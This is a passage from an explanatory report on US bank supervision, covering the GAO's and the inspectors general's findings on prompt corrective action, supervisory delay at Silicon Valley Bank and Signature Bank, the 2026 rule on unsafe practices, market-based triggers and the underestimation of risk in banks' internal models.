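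The regulators told GAO that the rules were not designed for so steep a downturn. Nearly half of the 270 banks that failed after entering the process had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less. When they entered it, 108 were already significantly or critically undercapitalized, so the milder measures had no time to work before harsher ones also applied. The Federal Reserve added that troubled banks had been unable to raise capital in the crisis, a problem the rules did not cause. GAO replied that the rules matter most in a banking crisis.

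### Signs that came before capital fell

GAO also tested whether other figures would have given earlier warning. It used indicators that had predicted failures in the 1980s and early 1990s to estimate each bank's chance of failing within a year, which was about 2.8 percent for a typical bank. It then raised each indicator by one standard deviation, a measure of how much banks differ.

| Indicator, one standard deviation higher | Chance of failing within a year |
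|---|---|
| Nonperforming loans and repossessed property, as a share of assets | 7.8% |
| Concentration of lending in a few sectors | 3.7% |
| Securities the bank could sell quickly, relative to its liabilities | 2.3% |

The concentration measure squares each sector's share of the bank's loans and adds the results. A bank that lends equally to four sectors scores 0.25, while one with 70 percent of its loans in one sector and 10 percent in each of three others scores 0.52. Commercial property was the main problem in this crisis, but GAO preferred the broader measure because the next crisis may begin in another sector. Among banks with the same exposure to commercial property, those with more concentrated lending were more likely to fail.

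These indicators also identified the banks that the capital rules missed. In early 2008, the combined model estimated an average 20 percent chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without going through prompt corrective action, compared with about 3 percent for healthy banks. That is a useful warning, but a 20 percent chance means that about four in five banks with that score would still be open a year later. A supervisor required to restrict all of them would restrict many banks that were going to survive. GAO acknowledged this trade-off and did not propose a threshold.

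Supervisors already had most of this information. GAO found that of 252 banks that failed between the start of 2008 and September 2010, 82.5 percent had been on a supervisor's watch list in their last two years. The median time from going on the list to failure was 631 days. Examiners' ratings also gave warning. Examiners rate banks from 1 (soundest) to 5 (weakest), with separate ratings for capital, loans, management and other areas. Among failed banks that received a 3 in at least one area, the median time from that rating to failure was 459 days.

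Enforcement often came much later. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had no enforcement action until their last 180 days, not counting any under the capital rules. For 28 percent, the first action came in the last 90 days. Supervisors then became quicker, and the figures fell to about 22 and 8 percent for later failures. One bank went on a watch list at the end of 2007 and in December 2008 received an overall rating of 4, which indicates serious problems. Its supervisor took no enforcement action until June 30, 2009. Three months later its capital had fallen far enough for the 1991 rules to apply, and it eventually failed.

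This makes the FDIC's account of the 1980s harder to apply to other periods. A capital trigger is redundant if supervisors usually act before capital falls, but in 2008 many did not, and by the time the trigger forced them to act, the bank was often beyond saving. GAO therefore returned to its 1991 proposal and recommended that the agencies consider further triggers tied to unsafe practices.

GAO also surveyed 29 specialists from research, banking and the regulators. Twenty-three wanted to modify the rules, two to supplement them, two to replace them, one to abolish them and one to leave them alone. The most popular change was to make a bank's capital thresholds depend on how risky its business was, followed by raising the thresholds for every bank and then by adding another trigger. Of the 28 who answered a question about a trigger based on the quality of a bank's assets, 26 thought it would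 make the rules more effective.

The regulators agreed to consider the options, but the FDIC warned that triggers based on anything other than capital seemed more likely to have unintended consequences. GAO replied that the basis for this concern was unclear.

### Two crises compared

*Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?* (Balla, Prescott and Walter, 2015) compares the bank failures of 1986 to 1992, almost all of which came before the rules, with those of 2007 to 2013. The FDIC lost about 14 percent of failed banks' assets, minus any remaining capital, in the first period and about 24 percent in the second. An updated version, *A Comparison of Small Bank Failures and FDIC Losses* (Balla, Mazur and colleagues, 2017), finds a smaller increase for a sample of small banks, from an average of 21.0 percent to 26.3 percent. Neither version shows the fall in losses that Congress wanted.

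Supervisors obeyed the closure rule. In the quarter before failure, the average bank's capital was about −1.5 percent of assets in the first period and about +1.5 percent in the second. But a failed bank's assets typically sold for only 75 to 85 percent of the value in its accounts.

Suppose a bank reports assets of 100 that will actually sell for 80. If the supervisor closes it when its reported capital is −1.5, the bank owes 101.5 and the shortfall is 21.5. If the supervisor closes it at +1.5, the bank owes 98.5 and the shortfall is 18.5. Closing earlier saves 3, but to avoid any loss the supervisor would have to close the bank when it still reported capital of 20, which is four times the leverage ratio that makes a bank "well capitalized". The real weakness was in the accounts, because closing a bank at 2 percent avoids a loss only if its assets are worth nearly their reported value.

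The accounts may have gone wrong partly because some banks recorded a lot of interest as income before receiving it. This can be harmless, since some borrowers pay only once or twice a year, but it can also mean that a bank is still expecting payment from borrowers who are unlikely to pay. Balla and colleagues found that, in both crises, banks with more of this uncollected interest beforehand were more likely to fail and cost the FDIC more when they did.

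The researchers found that neither the change in banks' lending nor the deeper recession explained the larger losses. By 2006, small banks were lending far more to property developers, and the recession that followed was worse than the one in 1990. To separate these effects, the researchers estimated how banks with the characteristics of 1985 would have fared in the later crisis, and how the later banks would have fared in the earlier one. They also found that higher capital had made banks less likely to fail, which largely offset the added risk from property lending.

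### What failed banks cannot show

Regulators told GAO that they valued the rules despite the losses, partly because the rules provide a backstop when a bank contests an enforcement order. The rules also help state regulators close a bank when, as often happens, they face heavy local pressure to keep it open. Officials who sell failed banks for the FDIC said that the 90-day deadline gives buyers time to examine the accounts, which leads to higher bids. If so, losses should be lower at banks that went through the process. GAO's adjusted comparison provides some evidence that they were, but it is too weak to be conclusive.

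The regulators also said that banks hold more capital than the rules require because they want to stay well away from the triggers. A study of failed banks cannot test this, because a bank that raises enough capital to survive never enters the sample. Suppose that without the rules ten banks would fail, five costing the fund 10 each and five costing it 30 each. The total loss would be 200 and the average 20. If the rules persuaded the five banks with smaller losses to raise enough capital to survive, the total loss would fall to 150, but the average loss per failure would rise to 30. Looking only at the failed banks would then suggest that the rules had increased losses.

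Balla and colleagues report that 7.6 percent of commercial banks failed in the earlier crisis and 5.7 percent in the later one, although the later recession was much more severe. Multiplying those rates by the average loss per failure gives an expected cost to the deposit insurance fund of about 1.6 percent of assets for a typical bank in the first crisis and 1.5 percent in the second. This rough calculation ignores differences in bank size, but it suggests that the fund's overall exposure to small banks barely changed, even though each failure cost more and the economy did worse.

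It is unclear how much of the improvement came from prompt corrective action. Basel I also raised bank capital. In the later crisis, the government bought shares in many banks and extended deposit insurance, which probably saved some from failure. The researchers say their method cannot separate the effects of these policies. A cleaner test would compare banks covered by the 1991 rules with similar banks that were not, but the rules cover every insured bank in the country.

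## Why did supervisors still delay once the rules were in force?

Prompt corrective action lets supervisors decide whether to act until a bank's reported capital falls below a threshold, and most of the delay since 1991 has happened before that point. Supervisors generally met the closure deadlines. They were slower to make banks admit bad loans, to lower a bank's rating and to turn warnings into binding orders. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023 without reaching any capital threshold, about five years after examiners first raised concerns.

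### On time by the rules, and still late

*Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, examined how supervisors had used the 1991 rules between January 2006 and March 2010. In that period, 489 of 8,494 insured institutions became undercapitalized. The inspectors general studied the supervisory histories of 111 of them and of 118 other banks that supervisors had classed as problem banks but that never became undercapitalized. They also read 120 reviews of failed banks.

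Supervisors mostly did what section 38 required, and they closed critically undercapitalized banks promptly. The inspectors general concluded that this helped to stop troubled banks from taking large risks to restore their capital, and that it limited forbearance once a bank was undercapitalized. But 291 of the 489 banks failed, because few options remained by the time the compulsory measures applied.

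Of the undercapitalized banks in the sample, 86 percent had a formal enforcement action against them. Most of these actions came before the bank reached the capital trigger, but they usually came after its finances had begun to deteriorate. The reviews of failed banks often concluded that supervisors had seen the risks and should have stepped in sooner, although that is easier to say in hindsight.

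Supervisors found it hardest to restrain a risky bank that was still making money. An examiner who objects to a fast-growing bank's property lending has only a forecast of losses as evidence, while the bank is reporting profits. A capital trigger does not help, because retained profits add to the bank's capital.

Section 39, meant for seemingly healthy banks with weak management, had little effect in this crisis. The OCC used it to demand plans from 21 institutions. The other agencies rarely used it and preferred tools they considered more flexible and just as effective.

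In *When Time Is Not on Our Side* (2017), the economists Rebel Cole and Lawrence White studied 433 commercial banks that failed between 2007 and 2014. They concluded that closing these banks late may have cost as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the $49.8 billion that the FDIC expected the failures to cost.

A closure can meet the legal deadline and still be late, because a bank's reported capital triggers the 90-day deadline, and that capital depends on how the bank values its loans. Suppose a bank with assets of 100 and reported capital of 4 holds bad loans with a face value of 12, and has set aside 2 to cover losses on them. If the loans are really worth half their face value, the bank has lost 6 but recognized only 2. The other 4 would wipe out its capital, yet by its reported figures the bank is adequately capitalized and no deadline applies.

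The $18.5 billion is an upper estimate. As a share of the total, it is far higher than the 2 percent that the FDIC's researchers calculated for the 1980s, but they counted little more than the expense of keeping the banks open. Cole and White also sampled only banks that failed. A supervisor who judged every weak bank's loans more harshly would have closed some that recovered, and a full account would include the cost of those mistakes.

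### The same bank under two supervisors

How soon a bank admits its losses depends partly on who examines it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares the ratings that state and federal supervisors give the same US banks. Many state-chartered banks have both kinds of supervisor, who take turns examining them on a fixed schedule. Because the schedule doesn't depend on the bank's condition, a consistent difference in ratings must come from the supervisors.

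Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly reversed this by upgrading them more often when their turn came. Under federal supervision, the banks also reported worse loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits. A rule tied to a number therefore still leaves the supervisor some discretion, because the number partly depends on how strict the last examiner was.

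Banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts, which suggests that the leniency did harm. The rotation itself cannot show which supervisor was right. The researchers traced the leniency to the weight state supervisors gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to their more limited resources. They found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry. That counts against one version of Kane's argument about officials' self-interest, though an official who wants to spare the local economy a bank closure can cause just as much delay.

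Supervisors also seem more reluctant to act when many banks are in trouble at once. *Too Many to Fail?* (Brown and Dinç, 2011) studied bank failures in 21 emerging-market countries in the 1990s and found that a government was less likely to close or take over a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak. This held after accounting for the state of the economy, financial crises and the size of the bank. The effect was stronger for larger banks and for governments with large budget deficits. US thrift supervisors were in a similar position in the 1980s, when they could not afford to close insolvent institutions.

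The study suggests that discretion is least reliable in an industry-wide crisis, when the total cost of waiting is likely to be highest. A compulsory rule would be most useful then, but also hardest for a government to follow. The study covers other countries, so it does not test the 1991 rules.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which the Federal Reserve supervised, held deposits mainly from technology companies with venture-capital backing. About 94 percent of those deposits were above the insurance limit, so their owners had every reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. Signature Bank in New York, under the FDIC's supervision, also relied heavily on uninsured deposits and had ties to the digital-assets industry. GAO reported on both failures in March 2024. Its findings, together with those of its preliminary review in April 2023 and of the Fed's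 own inquiries, give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Examiners identify concerns at both banks |
| 2019–2021 | SVB's assets grow by 198 percent and Signature's by 134 percent, against a median of 33 percent at 19 similar banks |
| 2021 | The Fed issues six warnings to SVB about its readiness for a shortage of cash |
| June 2022 | The Fed downgrades SVB |
| July or August 2022 | The Fed begins an informal enforcement action against SVB (GAO has given both months) |
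| March 8, 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities and a plan to raise capital |
| March 9 | Depositors withdraw more than $40 billion, and managers expect to lose another $100 billion the next day |
| March 10 | California's regulator closes SVB, with the enforcement action still unfinished |
| March 11 | The FDIC sharply downgrades Signature |
| March 12 | New York's regulator closes Signature |

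The 2021 warnings come from San Jose Inside's *Federal Reserve's Repeated Warnings Were Not Enough to Save Silicon Valley Bank*, and the figures for the run come from *Key Takeaways*, part of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure.

Both banks had strong capital ratios until the end. SVB's accounts for 2022 showed a leverage ratio of about 8 percent, when 5 percent is enough to count as well capitalized. It also had about $15 billion of losses on long-dated bonds, which had fallen in value as interest rates rose. Accounting rules let SVB leave those losses out of its capital because it intended to hold the bonds until they matured. It had also sold its protection against rising rates during 2022, according to McMurray, in *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?*

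Section 38 therefore never applied. Even if it had applied in the last week, it might not have helped much, because the rules generally give an undercapitalized bank 45 days to submit a plan, and SVB closed two days after its announcement. Any useful intervention had to come in the previous year or earlier, when the decision was entirely up to the Fed.

The FDIC's early estimates put the deposit insurance fund's losses at about $20 billion for SVB and $2.5 billion for Signature. In November 2024, GAO put the fund's net loss for the two banks together at only $3.2 billion. Most of the difference is probably the cost charged to other banks. The government protected all deposits at both banks, including those above the insurance limit, and the law requires the FDIC to recover the cost of such a rescue from other banks through a special charge.

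### Why the warnings did not become orders

For banks that still have enough capital, all three federal supervisors have measures that escalate with the examiners' 1-to-5 ratings. Under the Fed's guidance, a rating of 3 generally leads to an informal action, such as a written agreement to fix the problem, and a rating of 4 or 5 to a formal one, such as a cease-and-desist order. The measures below these are "matters requiring attention", written warnings that tell a bank what to correct. SVB had 31 open warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

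GAO found that the Fed's examiners had generally explained their concerns to SVB properly. The guidance for escalating those concerns gave examiners ten factors to weigh, including the bank's rating, its open warnings and its record of fixing earlier problems, but it often set no measurable criteria for recommending an enforcement action. An examiner could consider all ten factors, decide to wait for the next examination, and still be following the guidance.

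The Fed also had no deadline for complex cases. The OCC, by contrast, aims to present a proposed action to a bank within 180 days of starting the examination that uncovered the problem. The Fed's action against SVB was still unfinished after seven or eight months. The Fed also took about ten months to issue an informal action against another large institution that it had downgraded in June 2022. However, the Fed must coordinate many of these actions with state regulators and cannot bind them to a timetable.

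In its November 2024 report, GAO added a legal explanation. The Fed had guidance on how a board should govern a bank and manage its risks, but no regulation or enforceable standard. Since 2021 the Fed has also committed, in its rules, not to take enforcement action merely because a bank has departed from guidance. An examiner who thought SVB's risk management was poor therefore had no binding governance standard to cite.

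Fed officials disagreed that this was a gap. They said that warnings had been enough to deal with weak governance, that the parent companies of large banks already faced binding standards, and that the law lets the Fed act against any unsafe practice. SVB casts doubt on the claim about warnings. The Fed did have the power to act against unsafe practices, but an examiner using it has to argue that a particular practice is unsafe, usually against the bank's lawyers and sometimes before the bank has lost any money.

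The OCC has had enforceable standards for large banks since 2014, and its examiners told GAO that these made escalation easier. GAO checked 101 of the OCC's concerns at 19 institutions and found no case where the OCC failed to escalate when its own criteria required it. At one community bank, examiners criticized the bank's handling of risk and about three months later began examining its financial-technology business. That examination led to an informal action and a compulsory plan. When the bank failed to comply and kept expanding the business, the OCC took formal action.

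This is encouraging, particularly because the OCC's formal actions had fallen more steeply than any other agency's in the 1980s. But GAO used a small, unrepresentative sample, and it tested whether the OCC followed its procedures, not whether the OCC's banks were any less likely to fail.

The FDIC's delays had partly internal causes. Examiners at two banks told GAO that managers had changed their conclusions without consulting them or had not welcomed dissent. Unlike the other agencies, the FDIC did not move the managers responsible for large banks to a new bank every few years, a practice meant to keep them from becoming too close to the bank. GAO recommended that it do so, and the FDIC disagreed. In August 2023 the FDIC told examiners to consider escalating any serious concern that a bank had left uncorrected for a full examination cycle. That instruction would have applied to Signature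 as early as 2019, but examiners could still have decided not to escalate.

Congress had already tried again to make supervisors act earlier. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Fed to write a rule on "early remediation", so that large institutions would have to fix problems before their finances deteriorated. The rule was due to take effect in January 2012, but the Fed never finished it. Officials told GAO that other rules achieve much of what Congress wanted, though they acknowledged that some substantive requirements remain unimplemented. Much the same had happened to section 39 in the 1990s.

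After the 2023 bank failures, GAO renewed its proposal to Congress for triggers based on measures other than capital, and suggested interest-rate risk, concentrated lending and poor management. Congress had not acted by February 2026. In August 2026, Fed staff said they were still evaluating their criteria for escalation, more than two years after the Fed agreed to clarify them.

### The 2026 rule on unsafe practices

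Since then, US supervision has moved away from what GAO wanted. Federal law allows supervisors to issue orders against an "unsafe or unsound practice" but does not define the phrase. Courts have often relied on a description that a federal regulator, John Horne, gave Congress in 1966, which covers imprudent conduct whose *possible* consequences include abnormal risk or loss. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed a narrower test. Imprudent conduct would count only if it was *likely* to do material harm to the bank's finances, had already done so, or created a material risk of loss to the insurance fund.

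The agencies also proposed to limit warnings. Under the proposal, examiners could issue a matter requiring attention only for a violation of banking law or for imprudent conduct that had caused material financial harm, or could reasonably be expected to cause such harm or a material risk of loss to the fund. For anything less, they could offer an observation but could not treat it as a warning. The agencies adopted the rule with some modifications in August 2026, and it took effect on November 2 (OCC, 2026). The Fed did not join them but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

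Supporters of the change argue that supervisors had been spending too much effort on minor process failings. One told the agencies that a high percentage of supervisory findings concern nonfinancial risks and that bank staff spend more and more time satisfying examiners. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech that the old approach led examiners and SVB to "overlook or downplay" interest-rate and liquidity risks, according to a summary by Starling, the consulting firm the Fed hired to review the bank's failure. The OCC and the FDIC also cite SVB as a reason to concentrate on material financial risk.

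SVB's history gives this argument some support. A bank with 31 open warnings may well lose sight of the few about problems that could destroy it, and so may its supervisor. The Fed's 2023 review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was. But the six warnings of 2021 were about the bank's ability to find cash in an emergency, which it could not do in March 2023. Examiners had identified a material financial risk but failed to make the bank deal with it, and a narrower definition does not address that failure.

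Requiring supervisors to show that harm is likely could also make early action harder. Opponents told the agencies that poor policies and procedures can be leading indicators of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their supervisory experience. Yet the inspectors general had found in 2011 that examiners' concerns about management and loan quality were the leading indicators of which banks would get into difficulty. The two positions do not quite contradict each other, because a bank can have untidy paperwork and capable managers. Even so, supervisors will usually have to wait longer to show that harm is likely than to show that it is possible, and no compulsory trigger ensures early action instead.

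### What the Fed says about its own delay

In September 2026 Bowman announced the initial findings of Starling's review. Supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022, as Once (2026) reported in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*. The review blamed their inaction on a long-standing culture of risk aversion. Examiners believed they were personally safer doing nothing than taking an action that might prove wrong, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. These findings are close to Kane's account of the 1980s.

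The review rests on fairly thin evidence. Its interim report draws on interviews with 16 employees of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. The review is also politically contentious. Bowman said that a 2018 law loosening the rules for large regional banks had not caused the delays, whereas the Fed's 2023 review had given that law a key role in the failure. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the new report "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history".

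The Fed now requires examination teams to send its supervision leadership a monthly report on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. Senior staff should therefore learn of an examiner's hesitation while the bank is still open, whereas the loss reviews Congress created in 1991 begin only after a bank has failed. But the reports do not oblige anyone to act. The Fed has meanwhile cut its supervision division by about 30 percent and plans to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026).

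## What makes a trigger timely, and how do firms get round it?

A timely trigger obliges a supervisor to act while action can still reduce the loss. Capital ratios usually fall too late, but earlier signs of trouble are less reliable, so a supervisor who relies on them will restrict sound banks more often. Firms adapt to whatever measure the supervisor uses. When regulators let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, the banks reported lower risks where the estimates determined how much capital they needed.

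### False alarms

Suppose 20 of 1,000 banks will fail, and a test flags 16 of them in advance. The test also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 sound banks, or 49, so 49 of the 65 flagged banks are sound. The test is fairly accurate, but sound banks are so much more common that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct warnings. GAO's early indicators had a similar problem in 2008.

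The supervisor can change the balance by moving the threshold. The table adds two invented alternatives and assumes that acting early saves 20 at each failing bank. The last three columns show the total saving minus the cost of restricting sound banks if the measure is cheap, moderate or expensive.

| Threshold | Failing banks flagged | Sound banks flagged | Sound share of flagged | Net saving if each false alarm costs 0.5 | If it costs 2 | If it costs 5 |
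|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only severe weakness | 10 | 10 | 50% | 195 | 180 | 150 |
| Original test | 16 | 49 | 75% | 295.5 | 222 | 75 |
| Flags mild weakness | 19 | 147 | 89% | 306.5 | 86 | −355 |

No single threshold is best for every measure. A supervisor can act on mild weakness if it only asks for a plan, but it needs stronger evidence to stop a bank from growing or replace its managers.

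The table makes the highest threshold look better than it is, because a bank that already shows severe weakness has usually lost much of what the supervisor hoped to save. If acting that late saved only 8 per bank, the 150 in the last column would fall to 30, and the original test would be the better choice even for the expensive measure.

### Why a supervisor who can choose will wait

Kane blamed delay on officials' self-interest, but a supervisor who cares only about the public can have the same problem. Suppose that closing a weak bank costs the public 6, while leaving it open costs 5 on average because some weak banks recover. The supervisor will then leave each weak bank open, and bankers can predict this. If they were certain that the supervisor would close weak banks, perhaps 2 banks in 100 would let themselves become weak, at a total cost of 12. If they expect leniency, perhaps 5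 will, at a total cost of 25. Choosing the cheaper option for each weak bank therefore roughly doubles the total cost.

Economists call this a commitment problem. *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure* (Mailath and Mester, 1994) examines which closure policies are credible when the regulator cannot bind itself in advance. In the model in *Capital Forbearance in the Bank Recovery and Resolution Game* (Martynova, Perotti and Suarez, 2022), reputational, political, economic and fiscal costs all weaken a supervisor's commitment to act. Banks then have less reason to repair themselves, and the supervisor may eventually have to deal with more failures than if it had been strict.

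A compulsory trigger solves this problem if the legislature does not change it during a crisis. But the trigger need not always require prompt closure. Kocherlakota and Shim (2005), in *Forbearance and prompt corrective action*, describe an economy in which forbearance is sometimes the better policy. Entrepreneurs borrow from banks for long-term projects and pledge collateral. For example, someone might pledge a house to borrow money for a restaurant. The bank can collect only as much as the collateral is worth, because a borrower who owes more can walk away with the business. If house prices collapse, the restaurant is as good an investment as before, but the bank cannot recover the full loan and taxpayers have to repay the depositors.

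A simplified version shows why the odds matter. Depositors put in 1, a finished project produces 1.5, and stopping it early returns the original 1. The bank can collect the full 1.5 in normal times but nothing after house prices collapse.

- If the chance of a collapse is 10 percent, the bank can expect to collect 1.35. That is enough to repay depositors and to pay taxpayers an insurance premium in good times that covers the rescue in bad ones. The regulator should let every project finish.
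- If the chance is 50 percent, the bank can expect to collect only 0.75. Taxpayers would lose on average and would not agree to provide the insurance, so the regulator has to stop some projects and recover what it can.

Kocherlakota and Shim conclude that a regulator should forbear after a collapse in collateral values that was very unlikely beforehand and act promptly after one that was likely. If the likelihood was in between, the regulator in their model stops only the projects whose collateral collapses near the end, when little growth is left to lose. They suggest that Japan's much-criticised forbearance in the 1990s may have been the right policy by this standard.

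The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The shock hits every bank's collateral at once, regardless of how well the bank was run. The projects are always worth finishing, whereas the insolvent bank in the earlier example wanted to make a bet that lost money on average. Liquidation is cheap, and the model leaves out moral hazard. Kocherlakota and Shim contrast this with an earlier model of Shim's in which bankers can secretly shirk. In that model, the regulator should always act promptly, closing some undercapitalized banks at random and rescuing others.

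Forbearance is therefore easiest to defend when an unexpected outside shock hits a sound business. But a supervisor would have to tell bad luck from bad management during a crisis, and one who wanted to delay could always say that nobody had seen the shock coming.

### Letting investors pull the trigger

Relying on market prices also limits the supervisor's discretion. Investors have their own money at stake and revise their views every day. *A New Capital Regulation for Large Financial Institutions* (Hart and Zingales, 2011) proposes a trigger based on the price of credit default swaps (CDSs), contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's default. At a CDS price of 100 basis points, or 1 percent, insuring $10,000 of a bank's debt costs $100 a year.

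They prefer CDS prices to share prices because shareholders benefit from risk. Take two banks that each owe 100. One bank's assets will certainly be worth 115, so its shares are worth 15. The other's assets will be worth either 140 or 80, with equal odds, so its shares are worth 20 on average, even though it has a 50% chance of defaulting.

Under the proposal, a large institution would have to issue some long-term debt that ranks behind its deposits and other critical obligations. If the CDS price on that debt averaged more than, say, 100 basis points over a month, the institution could issue shares to reassure investors. If the price stayed high, the regulator would have to run a stress test. If the institution passed, it would receive a public investment on the same terms as its existing creditors. If it failed the test, the regulator would replace the chief executive, wipe out the shareholders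 and make the long-term creditors lose at least 20 percent.

The test is meant to stop speculators from bringing down a healthy bank by driving up its CDS price. It also restores some of the regulator's discretion, but a regulator who passes a bank too easily has to put public money into it.

Hart and Zingales checked two thresholds against the 2008 crisis, using seven institutions that failed or needed rescue and five that survived.

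| CDS threshold | Failed or rescued: above it nine months before | Above it six months before | Survivors that crossed it before September 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 basis points | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 5 |
| 40 basis points | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 5 |

They favour a threshold of 100 basis points, and argue that the two survivors it flagged, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, probably did need more capital. CDS prices could have given regulators six months' useful warning about Washington Mutual. By March 2008, the prices implied a 30 percent chance that it would default within a year, but regulators did not take it over until September 25. However, the evidence covers only twelve institutions in one crisis, the threshold was chosen after the event, and CDS prices gave no sign of trouble before the summer of 2007.

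Prices become harder to interpret once a supervisor acts on them, because investors try to predict what it will do. Suppose a troubled bank's shares are worth 60 without help, and intervention would add 30. Investors who expect intervention will pay 90. But they would also pay 90 for a somewhat healthier bank that needs no help, so the supervisor cannot tell the two banks apart by price. If it decides not to intervene at 90, investors will pay only 60 for the troubled bank. But at 60 the supervisor would intervene, which would make the shares worth 90.

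*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows that a supervisor can escape this circle only if it has good information of its own, so market prices are a poor substitute for examiners. If examiners in the example can estimate a bank's unaided value to within less than 15 either way, they can tell the bank worth 60 from the one worth 90. If their estimates are any worse, the model has no consistent price, which in a real market could mean that trading breaks down.

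A promise to act whenever the price reaches a set level does not solve the problem either, because the supervisor would still have to intervene at some banks it would rather leave alone, or withhold help it would rather give. A separate security that paid out if the supervisor intervened would work in theory, because its price would show how much of the share price came from expected help. A later paper, *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015), finds that a government may do best to promise to rely less on market prices.

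Some evidence suggests that investors do think this way. Bond and colleagues cite a study in which the price of weaker banks' debt rose after an unexpectedly poor examination rating, as one would expect if investors thought the supervisor would now step in.

The circularity disappears if intervention makes the security worth less, because investors who expect intervention then push a weak bank's price down further. The 20 percent loss in Hart and Zingales's proposal is meant to have this effect. But investors must believe that the government would impose the loss, and Hart and Zingales acknowledge that the rescues of 2008 made CDS prices a less reliable guide to insolvency. A market trigger thus depends on the same commitment that supervisors lacked.

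### How banks manage the numbers

The simplest way to avoid a capital trigger is to postpone a loss, as the bank in the earlier example did when it recognized only a third of its losses on bad loans. If a borrower cannot repay, the bank can extend the loan and lend the borrower enough to keep up the interest payments, so the loan looks healthy. Triggers in private contracts have the same weakness. The British bank Lloyds issued bonds that would turn into shares if its tier 1 capital ratio fell below 5 percent, but according to Hart and Zingales, that trigger would not have operated even at the worst point of the crisis.

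If many banks manage their ratios like this, reported capital should bunch just above each threshold, with few banks just below. Bunching alone does not prove manipulation, because a bank that raises new capital to stay clear of the trigger, as the rules intend, will end up in the same place. A supervisor could check later results, since banks that only postponed their losses should then report unusually large ones.

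Internal risk models allow subtler adjustments. Under the Basel II international standards, which Germany introduced in 2007, a large bank could estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed for the loan. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to have used it internally for at least three years.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether German banks' estimates were honest. Banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. Two banks could therefore lend to the same firm in the same year while only one had a capital requirement that depended on its estimate. Both were predicting the same event, so their estimates should have been about the same on average. The estimates that determined capital were 22 to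 29 percent lower, which cut the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent at a typical level of risk.

The banks seem to have known that they were underestimating the risk. They charged at least as much interest on these loans as on the others, and losses on these loans were similar or higher. The underestimates were also largest where they saved the most capital, and banks that were short of capital reported lower risks than other banks did for the same firm. If the banks had used actual default rates, their capital requirement for the loans covered by models would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

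The problem was worst in new lending. For loans made in the year after the reform, the models underestimated defaults in 2010 by about 1 percentage point more than for loans made in the year before. Banks did not lower their estimate for an existing borrower when the loan moved to the new system, so outright fraud does not explain the pattern. The pattern resembles Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

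Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data used internal models, though they made about half the loans. The effect was weaker for borrowers with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with the rating. Very few borrowers had such a rating, so this is weak evidence.

### A limit on what models can save

International regulators responded with the output floor, part of the Basel III standards they completed in 2017. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) uses the regulators' own example. A bank's models put its risk-weighted assets at 76, while the standard weights give 140. The floor is 72.5 percent of 140, or 101.5. The bank must use the higher of its own figure and the floor, so it uses 101.5. With a capital requirement of 8 percent, it needs capital of 8.12 instead of 6.08. Under the standard weights alone, it would need 11.2.

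Regulators had already tried checking the models one by one. The European Central Bank's review of banks' models, which ran from 2016 to 2021, produced more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, but large differences between banks remained.

The floor limits what a bank can gain from optimistic estimates, but a bank whose models give a figure well above the floor can still reduce the capital it must hold by underestimating its risks. The floor also has a drawback, because once it applies, a bank that switches to safer loans with the same standard weight gets no reduction in its requirement.

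Governments are still introducing the floor, and some are reconsidering it. The European Union set it at 55 percent for 2026 and plans to reach 72.5 percent in 2030, with exceptions for some loans until at least 2032. In a 2026 consultation, the European Commission asked whether to change it. The European Banking Federation, an industry group, wants a weaker floor, while Arnal and Lannoo argue against weakening it. The United Kingdom will phase its floor in between January 2027 and January 2030, according to KPMG. The rules that the United States proposed in March 2026 have no general floor, but they would also abolish most internal models for credit and operational risk, so a floor would have much less effect.

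### What a usable trigger needs

A usable trigger has to be early, hard to manipulate and verifiable by an outsider, and it has to lead to a step that still helps.

How early a trigger must come depends on the step it is meant to prompt. If a bank needs six months to find new shareholders, a trigger that gives three months' notice comes too late, however well it predicts failure. Three months may be plenty of time to find a buyer.

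No measure is completely safe from manipulation, but a supervisor can combine measures that are hard to manipulate at the same time. A bank that understates the risk of its loans improves its risk-weighted ratio but not its leverage ratio. Delaying the reporting of a loss improves both, so the supervisor also needs examiners who read the loan files.

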